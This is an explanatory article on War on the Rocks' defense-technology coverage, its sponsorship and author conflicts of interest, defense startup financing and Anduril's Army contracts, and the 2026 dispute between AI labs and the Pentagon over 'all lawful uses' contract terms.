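# War on the Rocks on AI Labs, Defense Startups and Pentagon Contracts

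## War on the Rocks and who writes in it about defense technology

War on the Rocks is an American online magazine of essays and podcasts on strategy, defense and foreign affairs. Ryan Evans founded it in 2013, and *Ryan Evans on 10 Years of War on the Rocks* (Zelikow and Evans, 2023) marked its tenth anniversary in July 2023. Most of its writers have worked on the subjects they write about, as officers, diplomats, civil servants or scholars of war. They also include people from technology companies that want to sell to the American military, and skeptics of those companies' promises.

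Evans spent 2010 and 2011 in Helmand Province, Afghanistan, as a civilian social scientist on a U.S. Army Human Terrain Team, according to *Ryan Evans*, his World Policy Conference biography, which lists him as the magazine's chief executive and editor-in-chief. He came home disappointed with the quality of debate on foreign policy and started a podcast more or less as a hobby, he told Harshaw in *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*, a 2019 Bloomberg Opinion interview. Written commentary followed. Evans founded and directs Metamorphic Media LLC, which owns the magazine.

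The editors say their readers run from "grunts to admirals", with cabinet secretaries, spies and graduate students in between. That is a magazine describing itself, but one case Harshaw raised with Evans bears it out. An Air Force officer writing as "Ned Stark" published a string of criticisms of his service. The Air Force's chief of staff, General David Goldfein, answered him in writing and on the magazine's podcast, and offered him a job at the Pentagon. (He turned it down.)

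War on the Rocks' editors reject about 95 percent of submissions, according to its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*. They want authors with personal experience of the subject, and they treat military service, a government career and peer-reviewed publications as the most reliable signs of it. They refuse pitches from public relations firms and often send drafts to outside experts. Each author writes the short biography that runs under the essay, which the guidelines call "the place to brag about yourself". The guidelines contain no rule about declaring a financial interest. According to the site's *About* page, the editors "do not impose conclusions" on authors or readers.

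The funding has changed since Harshaw's interview. In 2019 he praised the site for carrying no ads, which he thought kept it clear of conflicts of interest in a field that government contractors dominate. Paying members brought in some money, though not much at first. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and media outlets, put their number at roughly 900 in 2017. The magazine still sells memberships, but it now also sells companies access to its audience. War on the Rocks' *Advertising* page offers them a "mini episode", a friendly, edited two-minute conversation with a founder or executive that runs inside the main podcast, and claims up to 100,000 listeners per episode. Companies can also sponsor events, from a dinner for fewer than 15 people to a bar buy-out with a live podcast. In a job advertisement for a director of partnerships, War on the Rocks called podcast advertising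 and event sponsorship "two critical revenue streams".

### Cogs of War and Booz Allen Hamilton

The magazine took its largest visible step in that direction on June 3, 2025, when it opened Cogs of War, a section on defense technology and the industry behind it, with its own podcast and newsletter. Booz Allen Hamilton pays for the section. The contractor sells consulting, engineering and software, including AI, mostly to the federal government.

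Evans (2025) began *Introducing Cogs of War* with a 1940 radio address in which Franklin Roosevelt told Americans that private industry would make most of the country's weapons and that the government would advance money for the factories. Evans thought the United States was again at such a point and had responded "only lethargically". He complained that newsletter roundups and self-congratulatory LinkedIn-style posts dominated talk about defense technology, and he promised opinion pieces, interviews, case studies of success and failure, and coverage of legislation. He said the sponsor, Booz Allen, provided the essential resources through its "generous support" and would use its expertise to help the magazine find neglected topics. But War on the Rocks kept "ultimate editorial control", which he said was a priority for Booz Allen too.

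The section recruits writers differently from the rest of the magazine. War on the Rocks' *Contribute to Cogs of War* page invites investors and industry leaders "from start-ups to primes" alongside policymakers, civil servants, servicemembers and analysts. The magazine still bans public relations firms, and editors and sometimes outside experts still review submissions. Executives may therefore argue for changes to procurement rules if they write the essays themselves.

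Evans hosted the podcast until May 2026, when he handed it to Jonathan Panter, a political scientist and former naval officer who also became the section's executive editor (Evans and Panter, 2026, *Meet the New Host of Cogs of War*).

### The buying terms

The essays use a few terms without explaining them. "The Pentagon" is the Department of Defense, which has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, under an order from President Trump.

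A prime is a large contractor that holds major weapons contracts directly with the Pentagon and subcontracts work to smaller firms. Panter (2025), in *A Skeptic's View of the Hype Machine and Business Model of Neo-Defense Tech*, counts five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman, Boeing and General Dynamics.

Most of the newer companies rely on venture capital, money that investment firms put into young businesses in exchange for shares. The investors expect most of these businesses to fail and a few to earn back the losses many times over. These startups usually enter the defense market through a pilot, a short paid trial of their product. Pilots are common. AFWERX, the Air Force's office for working with startups, awarded 1,436 in fiscal year 2020, according to *Reboot the Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (Pickett, 2022).

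The startup next needs a production contract, under which the military buys the product in quantity for regular use, but this is much harder to get. The money normally has to come from a budget that the Pentagon starts planning about two years ahead and that Congress must then pass, so a successful trial can end long before anyone has funds to buy the product. Meanwhile, the startup keeps paying its engineers. People in the trade call this gap the valley of death because many companies run out of money in it. Pickett described some of the survivors as zombies, firms that hang around until someone stops paying the web hosting fees.

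One way for a company to get from prototype to production is an other transaction agreement, a contract exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Officials use these agreements mostly for prototypes. If they chose the company through competition and the prototype works, they can award a production contract without holding a new competition.

Press releases about such deals tend to lead with the contract ceiling, which is the most the government may spend, not an amount it has promised to spend. Pickett's example of a good award was a counter-drone contract with a $1 billion ceiling that U.S. Special Operations Command gave the startup Anduril. Anduril's income from the contract depends on what the command orders, which can't be known from the ceiling alone.

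### Who the authors work for

According to his author note, Pickett "leads federal deployments for Scale AI", a company then worth $7.3 billion. Scale built its business on labeling the images and text from which other companies train AI systems, and it sells data services and AI software to the military. Pickett's job bore on his argument because he wanted the Pentagon to award production contracts to startups every year, and Scale was a startup with federal contracts. He disclosed his position in the second paragraph and used it as his credential, as the magazine encourages authors to do in its guidelines.

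Palantir executives have written for War on the Rocks several times. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, wrote an essay on why more valuable prime contractors would be good for the country. He also co-wrote one against the military's insistence on owning commercial intellectual property, an issue in which Palantir has an obvious stake because it licenses software. Akash Jain, who has led Palantir's U.S. government business, wrote about software acquisition with Christine Fox, a former acting deputy secretary of defense. Palantir's software combines information from separate databases and sensors so that analysts and commanders can work on it in one place. Its best-known military product is the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, through Maven during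 Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

Trae Stephens of Anduril wrote about rebuilding the defense industry, and his colleague Dustin Walker wrote about whether the industry is consolidating again. Stephens co-founded Anduril and is also a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invested in it, so he stood to gain in both roles. Anduril makes drones, counter-drone systems, and Lattice, software that connects such machines. According to Panter, in the summer of 2025 the company won a $100 million contract for the Army's command-and-control software and became the government's third supplier of rocket motors.

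People at established defense companies write for the magazine too. The same archive holds an essay on shipbuilding by Eric Chewning, an executive at the shipbuilder HII, and one on the defense sector's competitiveness co-written by Fatih Ozmen, who owns the contractor Sierra Nevada Corporation with his wife. Two of the magazine's managers also have ties to industry. Evans also founded Bedrock Knowledge, a software company whose market runs "from the Fortune 500 to the armed services", according to War on the Rocks' *Ryan Evans* page. Nicholas Hanson, the chief operating officer, previously worked at Vannevar Labs, a defense startup, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Nicholas Hanson*.

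### Whether the money shapes the essays

Panter's essay suggests that sponsorship and industry authors have not turned Cogs of War into promotional material for defense startups. It ran in the sponsored section on August 26, 2025, less than three months after the launch. He called Anduril a good company but questioned the industry's case for large numbers of cheap weapons and the business model he suspected was behind it. He was at the Council on Foreign Relations at the time and had no startup to promote. Nine months later the magazine put him in charge of the section, an unlikely choice if it wanted to keep startups happy.

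*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) opens with a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans in under a minute and 97 percent of them were viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. Richards and Arrington favor using AI to shrink headquarters staffs, but they qualify these results by noting that the company behind the tool had cleaned and reorganized the data before the software received the problem, and that the whole exercise lasted two weeks.

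Panter, in his later role, acknowledged that some people worried at the launch that the section would promote narrow interests. In *Cogs of War Turns One*, Panter (2026) answers that it "has proven itself independent and heterodox" and that Booz Allen insisted on editorial independence. He cites essays on why startups cannot finance long leases on shipyards and why a $1.5 trillion defense budget might slow reform. These essays are better evidence of independence than his assurance, since an editor whose section depends on a sponsor would not criticize that sponsor in an anniversary note.

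The skeptical essays are limited evidence of independence, however, because Booz Allen is not a venture-backed drone maker and an attack on Anduril's business model does it little harm. A harder test would be an essay arguing that the Pentagon spends too much on contractors like Booz Allen. War on the Rocks seems to treat the sponsor itself more gently. On the day Panter's essay appeared, the podcast released an interview with Booz Allen's chief executive, *Moving at the Speed of War with Horacio Rozanski of Booz Allen* (2025). The podcast directory Castfox lists another episode, from April 2026, titled "Why Booz Allen is Partnering With One of the World's Most Important VC Firms". According to the call for contributors, the podcast asks no "gotcha" questions. Neither episode shows that Booz Allen dictated anything, but a company that did not pay for the section would probably have had to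 wait longer for a second appearance.

The likelier influence is on who writes and what they assume. A magazine that selects writers for their experience will choose people who sell software to the Pentagon to write about selling it, because few others know how pilot programs fail. Evans's launch essay also committed the section to the premise that the American defense industry "demands urgent renewal", which he described as a conviction shared with Booz Allen. Startup founders, executives at the prime contractors and Panter can all accept that premise and still disagree about who should get the contracts. Somebody who thinks the Pentagon should buy less fits in less easily. The magazine as a whole does publish such people, including William Hartung, a longtime critic of the arms industry, who contributed to a roundup on foreign military sales.

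So the author notes are worth reading before the essays. An employer's interest does not make an argument wrong, and Pickett's figure for Air Force pilots is no less useful because it comes from someone at Scale AI. But claims that only an insider can make need more care. Pickett admitted that private startups do not publish their finances and that he based his picture of the industry's health on conversations, which he called "limited and anecdotal".

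The same questions will soon apply more directly to AI. In June 2026 the magazine advertised for an editor to run a new section on military AI, with a salary of up to $190,000. The advertisement, *Executive Editor for a Military AI Vertical*, lists duties that include balancing contributions from the private sector, academia and government, and working closely with the section's "sponsor(s) and partner(s)", which it does not name.

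## Venture-backed startups and the rise of Anduril

In April 2022 Pickett warned that the best venture capital firms would soon stop investing in the federal market. He thought too many defense startups were failing, even by venture capital's standards. Palantir was the only one in recent memory to have had a major initial public offering (IPO). An IPO is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market, and one of the main ways venture investors get their money out.

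He saw four possible fates for a defense startup. It could become another Palantir, though Palantir had needed years and a lawsuit against the Army to get there. A larger company could buy it, as Amazon's cloud business bought the messaging company Wickr, though usually for less than the investors had hoped. It could quietly drop its government work while its chief executive kept telling people it was in the public sector. Or it could become what he called a zombie. He attributed many of the retreats to pilot contracts. A startup that won one of the 1,436 the Air Force awarded in fiscal year 2020 would hire a defense team, and when no production contract followed, the board would tell the founders to cut their losses.

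Pickett proposed four remedies:

- Reward primes for building commercial software into their programs.
- Protect contracting officers who take a sensible risk that fails, since a bad bet now hurts their careers and a good one does little for them.
- Speed up facility clearances, the approvals a company needs before it can do classified work, which can take years.
- Award large production contracts to startups regularly. His model was Anduril's counter-drone deal with its $1 billion ceiling, and he wanted ten or more like it every fiscal year.

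He thought the military needed "30 Palantirs" working alongside the primes. Unlike some investors, he did not want to push the primes aside, and he doubted that any venture fund would back a startup to build intercontinental missiles.

Gevalt (2022), then a partner at Dcode Capital, answered Pickett a month later in *Fear Not the Demise of Venture Capital Funding for Defense*. Pickett had written that he would bet a substantial number of the companies on Dcode's website were zombies. She replied that more than 18 of Dcode's 115 companies had valuations above $1 billion and that together they had raised almost $19 billion. Those figures show that investors liked the companies, but they are little evidence of how much any of them earned from the Pentagon, which was what Pickett had complained about.

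Gevalt was more persuasive on IPOs. SpaceX was worth over $100 billion without having listed its shares, several times as much as Palantir, and Anduril had reached $4.6 billion in four years as a private company. She also thought founders were chasing the wrong prize. A program of record is a purchase with its own funded place in the federal budget, and outside a few exceptions like Anduril she saw no point in startups competing for one. They should work under a prime that already had the program, and spend less time courting generals and more with the program managers, contracting officers and users who decide what to buy. (She recommended doing this with the help of a venture firm like hers.)

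Stephens (2022), in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, blamed the way the government pays the primes. Taxpayers reimburse them for every hour of work, long before they have a working product, so they have little reason to invest in their own ideas. He put their spending on internal research at 1 to 4 percent of revenue, against 10 to 20 percent at major technology companies. His own company, Anduril, would pay for development itself, decide what to build without waiting for a specification, start from the software and sell a finished product. He promised that companies like it would save taxpayers billions of dollars. He did not spell out that the government saves only if it can still buy from another company, because a company that funds its own research has to recover the money through its prices.

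### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Pickett was wrong that private capital would soon dry up. He had endorsed a warning from Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who said in December 2021 that the Pentagon had "at most, two years" before that happened. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) reports that investors put $14.6 billion into defense technology in the first five months of 2026, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025, which was then a record. Anduril alone raised about a third of the 2026 sum in a $5 billion round in May, so the total is a weaker sign of an ordinary startup's prospects than it appears.

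That round valued Anduril at $61 billion, twice its previous valuation. Dina (2026) reported in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* that by October the company was letting current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of shares at a price that valued it at about $90 billion. Its 2025 revenue was $2.2 billion, so investors were paying about 41 times a year's sales, which makes sense only if they expect far larger contracts than Anduril has had so far. Lockheed Martin, which sells far more, was worth $130 billion in July, according to Jeans and Wang (2026) in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*.

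The record on IPOs is mixed. SpaceX went public in June 2026, four years after Pickett said it was close to doing so. Anduril has said it is in no hurry to list. Gevalt was right that a defense company can grow very large without going public. But the October sale gives cash to Anduril's staff, and investors who have not sold still have only a gain on paper.

The best test of Pickett's fourth remedy is the contract the Army gave Anduril on March 13, 2026. It runs for five years, with an option for five more, and has a ceiling of $20 billion (U.S. Army, 2026). Much of it reorganizes business Anduril already had. *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026) counts roughly 120 to 130 existing orders that the Army merged into it. The contract sets prices and volume discounts in advance, and the government no longer pays other contractors a markup for passing along Anduril's products.

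The first order under the contract was for $87 million, less than half of one percent of the $20 billion ceiling. If the Army spent the full amount evenly over ten years, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year, nearly as much as its 2025 revenue.

Each order has a fixed price, so Anduril keeps whatever it saves and pays for any overrun. This is close to what Stephens asked for in 2022, but the arrangement is risky. Mathews recalls that Boeing took a fixed-price deal of less than $5 billion to develop the KC-46 tanker and lost more than $7 billion on it. A loss on that scale would be harder for Anduril to absorb because it is much smaller than Boeing, and it would also hurt the Army units that had come to depend on Anduril's equipment.

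Pickett's ten awards a year are harder to count. Lynch (2026) reported 14 such "enterprise" contracts in eight months in *Smarter Acquisition*, an Army article published two days before the Anduril deal. But they replaced 118 older contracts, so they are mostly better terms for existing suppliers. The share of spending is a more useful measure. *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), Brian Katz's essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that startups received 1.3 percent of the money the Pentagon committed to contracts in 2025, up from 0.6 percent a year earlier. Pickett got the larger awards he wanted, but startups' share is still tiny and there are nowhere near 30 Palantirs.

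### A second valley of death

Katz, who works at the defense startup Vannevar, thinks the strongest young companies have crossed the valley Pickett described and now face another. They can get from prototype to production and sell the military tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment a year, but they struggle to get into the Pentagon's five-year budget plan, where a program can count on $100 million or more over several years. Without that commitment, a company has trouble justifying a new factory or hiring the people to run it.

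He gives three reasons. The commands that use a product and like it rarely control the long-term budget, and the offices that do have existing programs to run. New money is scarce, so a startup's drone usually has to displace an existing system backed by a contractor and members of Congress. And as a decision moves higher, more people can block it, while fewer of them are accountable for what happens in the field. Katz wants the Pentagon to name one official responsible for moving each successful product into the budget, and to cut older systems to make room. If that fails, he expects "zombie primes", companies too big for anyone to buy and too small to change the market. Investors would then pull back, as Pickett predicted in 2022.

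Katz and Gevalt disagree about programs of record. She told startups not to expect one, and he thinks they cannot become lasting suppliers without one. They are partly talking about different companies, since a small software firm can live on subcontracts but a drone manufacturer with a factory probably can't. Even Anduril's $20 billion contract doesn't show who is right. Katz lists contract ceilings, along with pilots and annual purchases, among the things companies have before they reach the long-term budget. The contract makes it easier for the Army to order from Anduril, but the Army still has to find the money for each order.

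### Panter's case against cheap weapons

Panter accepted in August 2025 that the primes had fallen behind in software and production rates, but he doubted the remedy that many startups and their investors were selling. They call it "cheap mass," meaning large numbers of inexpensive drones, missiles and unmanned boats. Its supporters point to Ukraine, where cheap weapons have forced Russia to use up expensive ones, and to the Red Sea, where the U.S. Navy fired costly missiles at the Houthis' cheap drones.

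Panter argues that Ukraine's drone boats worked because crews could launch them from shore, over short distances, against a Russian fleet that was bad at defending itself and controlling damage. In the Pacific, large crewed warships would have to carry such boats most of the way. Ukraine also had Western air defenses, intelligence and sophisticated missiles supporting its drones, and the American strikes on Iran in 2025 needed stealth bombers and submarine-launched cruise missiles. This shows that cheap drones would depend on expensive equipment to reach a fight with China. It doesn't show that they would be useless there, and Panter doesn't claim that it does. Katz concedes that the United States will go on relying on aircraft carriers and submarines, but argues that it also needs cheaper systems to last through a long war. The two differ mainly over how much of the budget should shift to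 those systems.

Panter argues that a company selling a cheap product does well only if customers keep using it up, which for weapons requires a major war. In peacetime, the military fills its warehouses and stops ordering. Primes keep their production lines open between wars by exporting, but allies can build simple weapons themselves. He concludes that it is nearly impossible to get rich on cheap hardware, even in large quantities.

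So Panter looks for the profit in software instead. A swarm of drones is effective only if the drones can communicate, and the more drones each operator controls, the more the software has to do. Anduril sells Lattice for this purpose, Shield AI has Hivemind, Helsing has Altra and Saronic has Echelon. Pentagon standards should in theory let all of these work together, but Panter thinks the military will settle on one or a few, because a "zoo of systems" would be hard to run and not especially profitable for anyone. A company might therefore sell its drones for little or no profit, wait until the military could not do without its software, and then charge for licences and updates for as long as the drones stayed in service.

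An invented example shows the effect on a budget. Suppose the Army buys 1,000 drones at their manufacturing cost of $20,000 each and pays a licence fee of $3,000 a year for each one. The manufacturer makes no profit on the $20 million sale, but it collects $3 million a year in licence fees, which add up to more than the purchase price during the seventh year. Over ten years, the Army pays $50 million, including $30 million for licences. A competitor's drone priced at $35,000 with no licence fee would cost 75 percent more up front, but less in total if the Army kept it for more than five years.

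This illustrates Panter's claims that cheap hardware may not stay cheap and that a company could give up its profit on drones and earn it back on software. It can't prove that Anduril or anyone else sets prices this way, that the Army couldn't switch to other software, or that the market will shrink to a few companies. The result also depends on the drones lasting ten years. If a war destroyed them in three months, the Army would spend nearly all the money on replacements and very little on licences.

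Panter cites no contract or price list for this either. He introduces the idea with "perhaps", but a few lines later he states as fact that the business model is "We are going to license and update your software." Later events give him some support. According to Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026), the Army's $87 million order in March 2026 was for Lattice, which the military's counter-drone task force chose as the common platform for any counter-drone system bought through the government's marketplace. This closely matches the position Panter described, in which other companies' equipment plugs into one company's central software.

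Anduril's other business fits his theory less well. It makes rocket motors, is building an autonomous aircraft for the Air Force, and in October 2026 announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion. These projects look more like the work of a traditional prime, since they are neither cheap hardware nor software licences. They better fit the last step of his argument, that most of the new companies will lose because the military has no use for dozens of competing command systems. He does not think a hundred contractors will replace today's five primes, and says "it will probably just be six or seven primes."

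### Whether the startups are consolidating the industry

Three months before Panter's essay, *Another Last Supper and a New Era of Defense Giants* (Hooper, 2025) had treated that outcome as a danger. At a dinner in 1993, which the industry still calls the last supper, Pentagon leaders told defense executives that budgets were about to fall and that many of their companies would have to merge or disappear. Hooper argued that the startups were repeating the mergers that followed. Anduril had bought Dive Technologies, Copious Imaging and Blue Force Technologies, and Shield AI had bought Martin UAV and Heron Systems. The military wants weapons that work together across land, sea and air, so it favors companies that can supply the whole package. Once only one company can, the government has to buy on that company's terms. Hooper advises small defense businesses for a living and said he was not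 neutral.

Hooper's figures come mostly from the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies fund research at small companies. Between 2016 and 2020, 11 percent of the companies received 40 percent of the Pentagon's awards. About 70 percent of companies with three or more earlier awards went on to receive larger second-stage grants, compared with about 25 percent of newcomers, although independent reviewers found no significant difference in the quality of their proposals. These figures are good evidence that the program favors previous winners, but poor evidence against Anduril, since Hooper himself says the most innovative companies of the past decade avoided the program at first and raised private money.

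Walker (2025), an Anduril employee, argued the other side a month later in *Giants and the Myth of America's New Defense Consolidation*. The three companies Anduril bought had brought in 28, 42 and 81 employees. If Anduril added those 151 people every quarter, it would need nearly 200 years to match Lockheed Martin's workforce. All defense technology companies together received less than 1 percent of contract awards, while the five largest primes received more than 33 percent. Anduril's purchase of Blue Force also gave the Air Force an extra bidder for its autonomous combat aircraft, and Anduril went on to beat Lockheed, Boeing and Northrop Grumman to a place in that program. The number of small businesses selling to the Pentagon fell by 48 percent between 2010 and 2023, but the number selling to the federal government as a whole fell by the same percentage, so it is hard to blame defense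 startups for the decline.

Walker made the stronger case on acquisitions, but one of his comparisons is out of date. He wrote that Anduril's valuation was a quarter of Lockheed's, and by October 2026 it was about 70 percent of Lockheed's July figure. He also underestimated the risk of vendor lock-in, which he thought the Pentagon's insistence on open interfaces would prevent. The Army describes Lattice as "proprietary, open-architecture" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Other companies can connect their sensors and weapons to it, but Anduril owns it, and replacing it would mean reconnecting everything. Hooper expected lock-in to come from acquisitions, but in this case a government office chose one company's product as the standard.

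The Army says the $20 billion contract will not replace competition on future programs. Lynch explains that under enterprise contracts generally, officials can place an order after either choosing a vendor competitively or getting approval to buy from a single source. How often they use single-source approval to buy from Anduril will show whether Hooper's worry was justified.

Both men treat the last supper as the point where the industry went wrong. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Myths of the Last Supper* disputes part of that history, arguing that the dinner did not cause the Pentagon's break with the technology sector and that the Clinton administration pushed for closer ties between the military and commercial companies.

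### Patriotism as a sales pitch

Stephens closed his 2022 essay with an appeal to engineers "looking for a higher purpose than building photo filters". Buchheim-Jurisson (2026), an Air Force veteran who invests in defense startups, thinks such appeals have gone too far. In *The Danger of Vibe Patriotism in Defense Tech*, he objects to companies describing their work as "service". Palantir has a campaign called "Why We Serve", and Anduril has written of "national service as a form of innovation".

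For Buchheim-Jurisson, people serve when the state can send them where they would not choose to go, at pay set by law, and they cannot refuse. Founders and investors may be just as patriotic, and what they build may matter more than anything a single soldier does, but they can quit. He puts civil servants somewhere in between, because they work for statutory pay and some deploy, but they can resign. His best example is a defense technology conference at Stanford where investors and founders showed solidarity with the troops by marching across campus with weighted rucksacks, which they could put down whenever they liked.

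He sees that talking this way reassures military buyers and helps companies recruit engineers who are tired of working on advertising. He worries because the same founders and investors lobby, fund think tanks and advise the government. If they come to feel that they share the burdens of war, he argues, they will push for a more aggressive foreign policy whose risks fall on other people. He names no decision that the language of service has changed, so this is a plausible fear more than a finding. The conflict of interest exists with or without that language, because an investor who urges the government to prepare for war with China stands to gain if he owns shares in a company that makes drones for such a war.

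## AI labs from bans on military use to contract disputes

Anduril's founders set out to sell to the military. The frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, started military work later, and some had rules against it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped its ban on military use in January 2024. By May 2026, it and six other technology companies had agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic was not among them and was fighting the government in court after refusing to permit two military uses of Claude.

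### OpenAI's 2024 policy change

OpenAI's usage policy used to prohibit activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The company removed "military and warfare" on January 10, 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The new policy still told users not to harm themselves or others, and listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

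The deleted wording seemed to bar the Department of Defense from using OpenAI's tools even to write computer code, purchase orders or summaries of intelligence reports. The new wording allowed such work if it did not involve weapons or injury. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that this left room for OpenAI to support military operations. She thought it disingenuous to treat a command-and-control system as separate from the weapons it directs.

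OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. In a later email he added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The later explanation is more convincing, because the phrase "military and warfare" was already easy to understand. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to legality. Two years later, the Pentagon demanded roughly the same shift from every lab.

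It is unclear how much changed in practice. OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the old ban, and some servicemembers already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

### Partnerships and the $200 million agreements

By the end of 2024 the labs were competing for military work, in what Hays (2024) called a "land grab" in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*. Most of them went through a company that already sold to the Pentagon:

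- Meta supplied Llama, a model that anyone can download. Its license had prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. These included Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and Booz Allen, the sponsor of Cogs of War.
- Anthropic supplied Claude to intelligence and defense agencies the same week. Palantir provided the software through which analysts would use it, and Amazon the secure cloud.
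- OpenAI agreed in December 2024 to supply models for Anduril's counter-drone systems, and Anduril contributed its data on drone threats.
- Scale AI won a Pentagon contract in March 2025 for Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents to help staffs draft and test military plans. Anduril and Microsoft supplied some of the technology.

A lab that sells through a contractor may not know how its model is being used. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

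In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The public knew little about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had sued to obtain.

The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to combat. They also agreed to exchanges that had little to do with delivering software. The Pentagon could brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI, and give them test data drawn from military tasks. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy, describe how their models performed and play through scenarios with officials. Google would lead seminars on responsible AI.

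All four also promised to forecast the risks of their upcoming models. Khlaaf, by now at the AI Now Institute, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges the dangers of its own product. The forecasts could still be useful, because a lab knows its unreleased models better than anyone else, but the Pentagon would need someone independent to check them.

The contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems", and Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, thinks this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended in public. The phrase is weak evidence for this, because an autonomous system may be a supply truck or a program that looks for intruders on a network. The documents are better evidence of how closely the labs were working with the military before the dispute. The government blacked out its descriptions of the products it added later,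 so outsiders can't tell how close those products came to weapons.

### The "all lawful uses" dispute

Morgan Plummer began a series on military AI in War on the Rocks in October 2025, several months before the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, with *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong* (Plummer, 2025). Among his later titles, "Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted" fits the Pentagon's position in that dispute, and "Operating AI in the Gray Zone: Drawing Clear Lines Before They Blur" fits Anthropic's.

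In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. This language lets the Pentagon use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's usage policy forbids. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four labs to accept it, Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree to the language.

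Amodei refused on February 26. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he said that Claude already helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that military decisions belonged to the department, but he insisted on two exceptions.

One was mass domestic surveillance. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and until recently no agency had the staff to piece together millions of them. AI can do this automatically for every person. If the practice is legal, an "all lawful uses" clause permits it, so the argument does not depend on suspecting the Pentagon of breaking the law.

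The other exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei thought they might prove critical to national defense and did not oppose them in principle, but he argued that today's models are not reliable enough. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly worries that a model's failure inside a military workflow can spread quickly. Amodei's argument is persuasive about current models, but it is less clear that the supplier should make the final decision. A lab knows best how its model fails, but the military knows the mission and the alternatives, and also tests its weapons.

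The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, responded by accusing Amodei of a "God-complex". The newspaper also noted that Amodei's stance could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers as the company prepared to go public.

Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, criticizes what the Pentagon did but presents its case well. If every contractor could reserve moral vetoes, unelected company boards would collectively shape military doctrine. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. This matters more for AI than for most weapons because a lab can change its model after the sale, while a missile maker has no say over a missile once it is delivered. On surveillance, the Pentagon side answered in DefenseScoop that Congress had already passed a robust set of laws and that the department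 complied with them.

The veto argument is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. A company's refusal limits the armed forces if only its model can do a job, but if several models can, the Pentagon has to spend some time and money switching. Amodei offered to help with the move to another supplier, and said that to his knowledge the two exceptions had not held up military use of Claude so far.

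### What OpenAI's contract restricts

OpenAI completed its own deal for classified networks on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". On February 28 the company published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) and named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

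The wording on weapons adds very little to existing rules. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause prohibits nothing. The Pentagon directive it cites, 3000.09, calls for testing and appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz made this point in a 2025 War on the Rocks essay, "Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled". The wording on high-stakes decisions also adds little, since it covers only decisions that already need human approval.

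OpenAI argues that the contract also holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if the government later relaxes them. The extract gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, which supports this reading for the testing requirement. But "applicable law" and "Department policy" are undated, and a court could read them as whatever is in force at the time.

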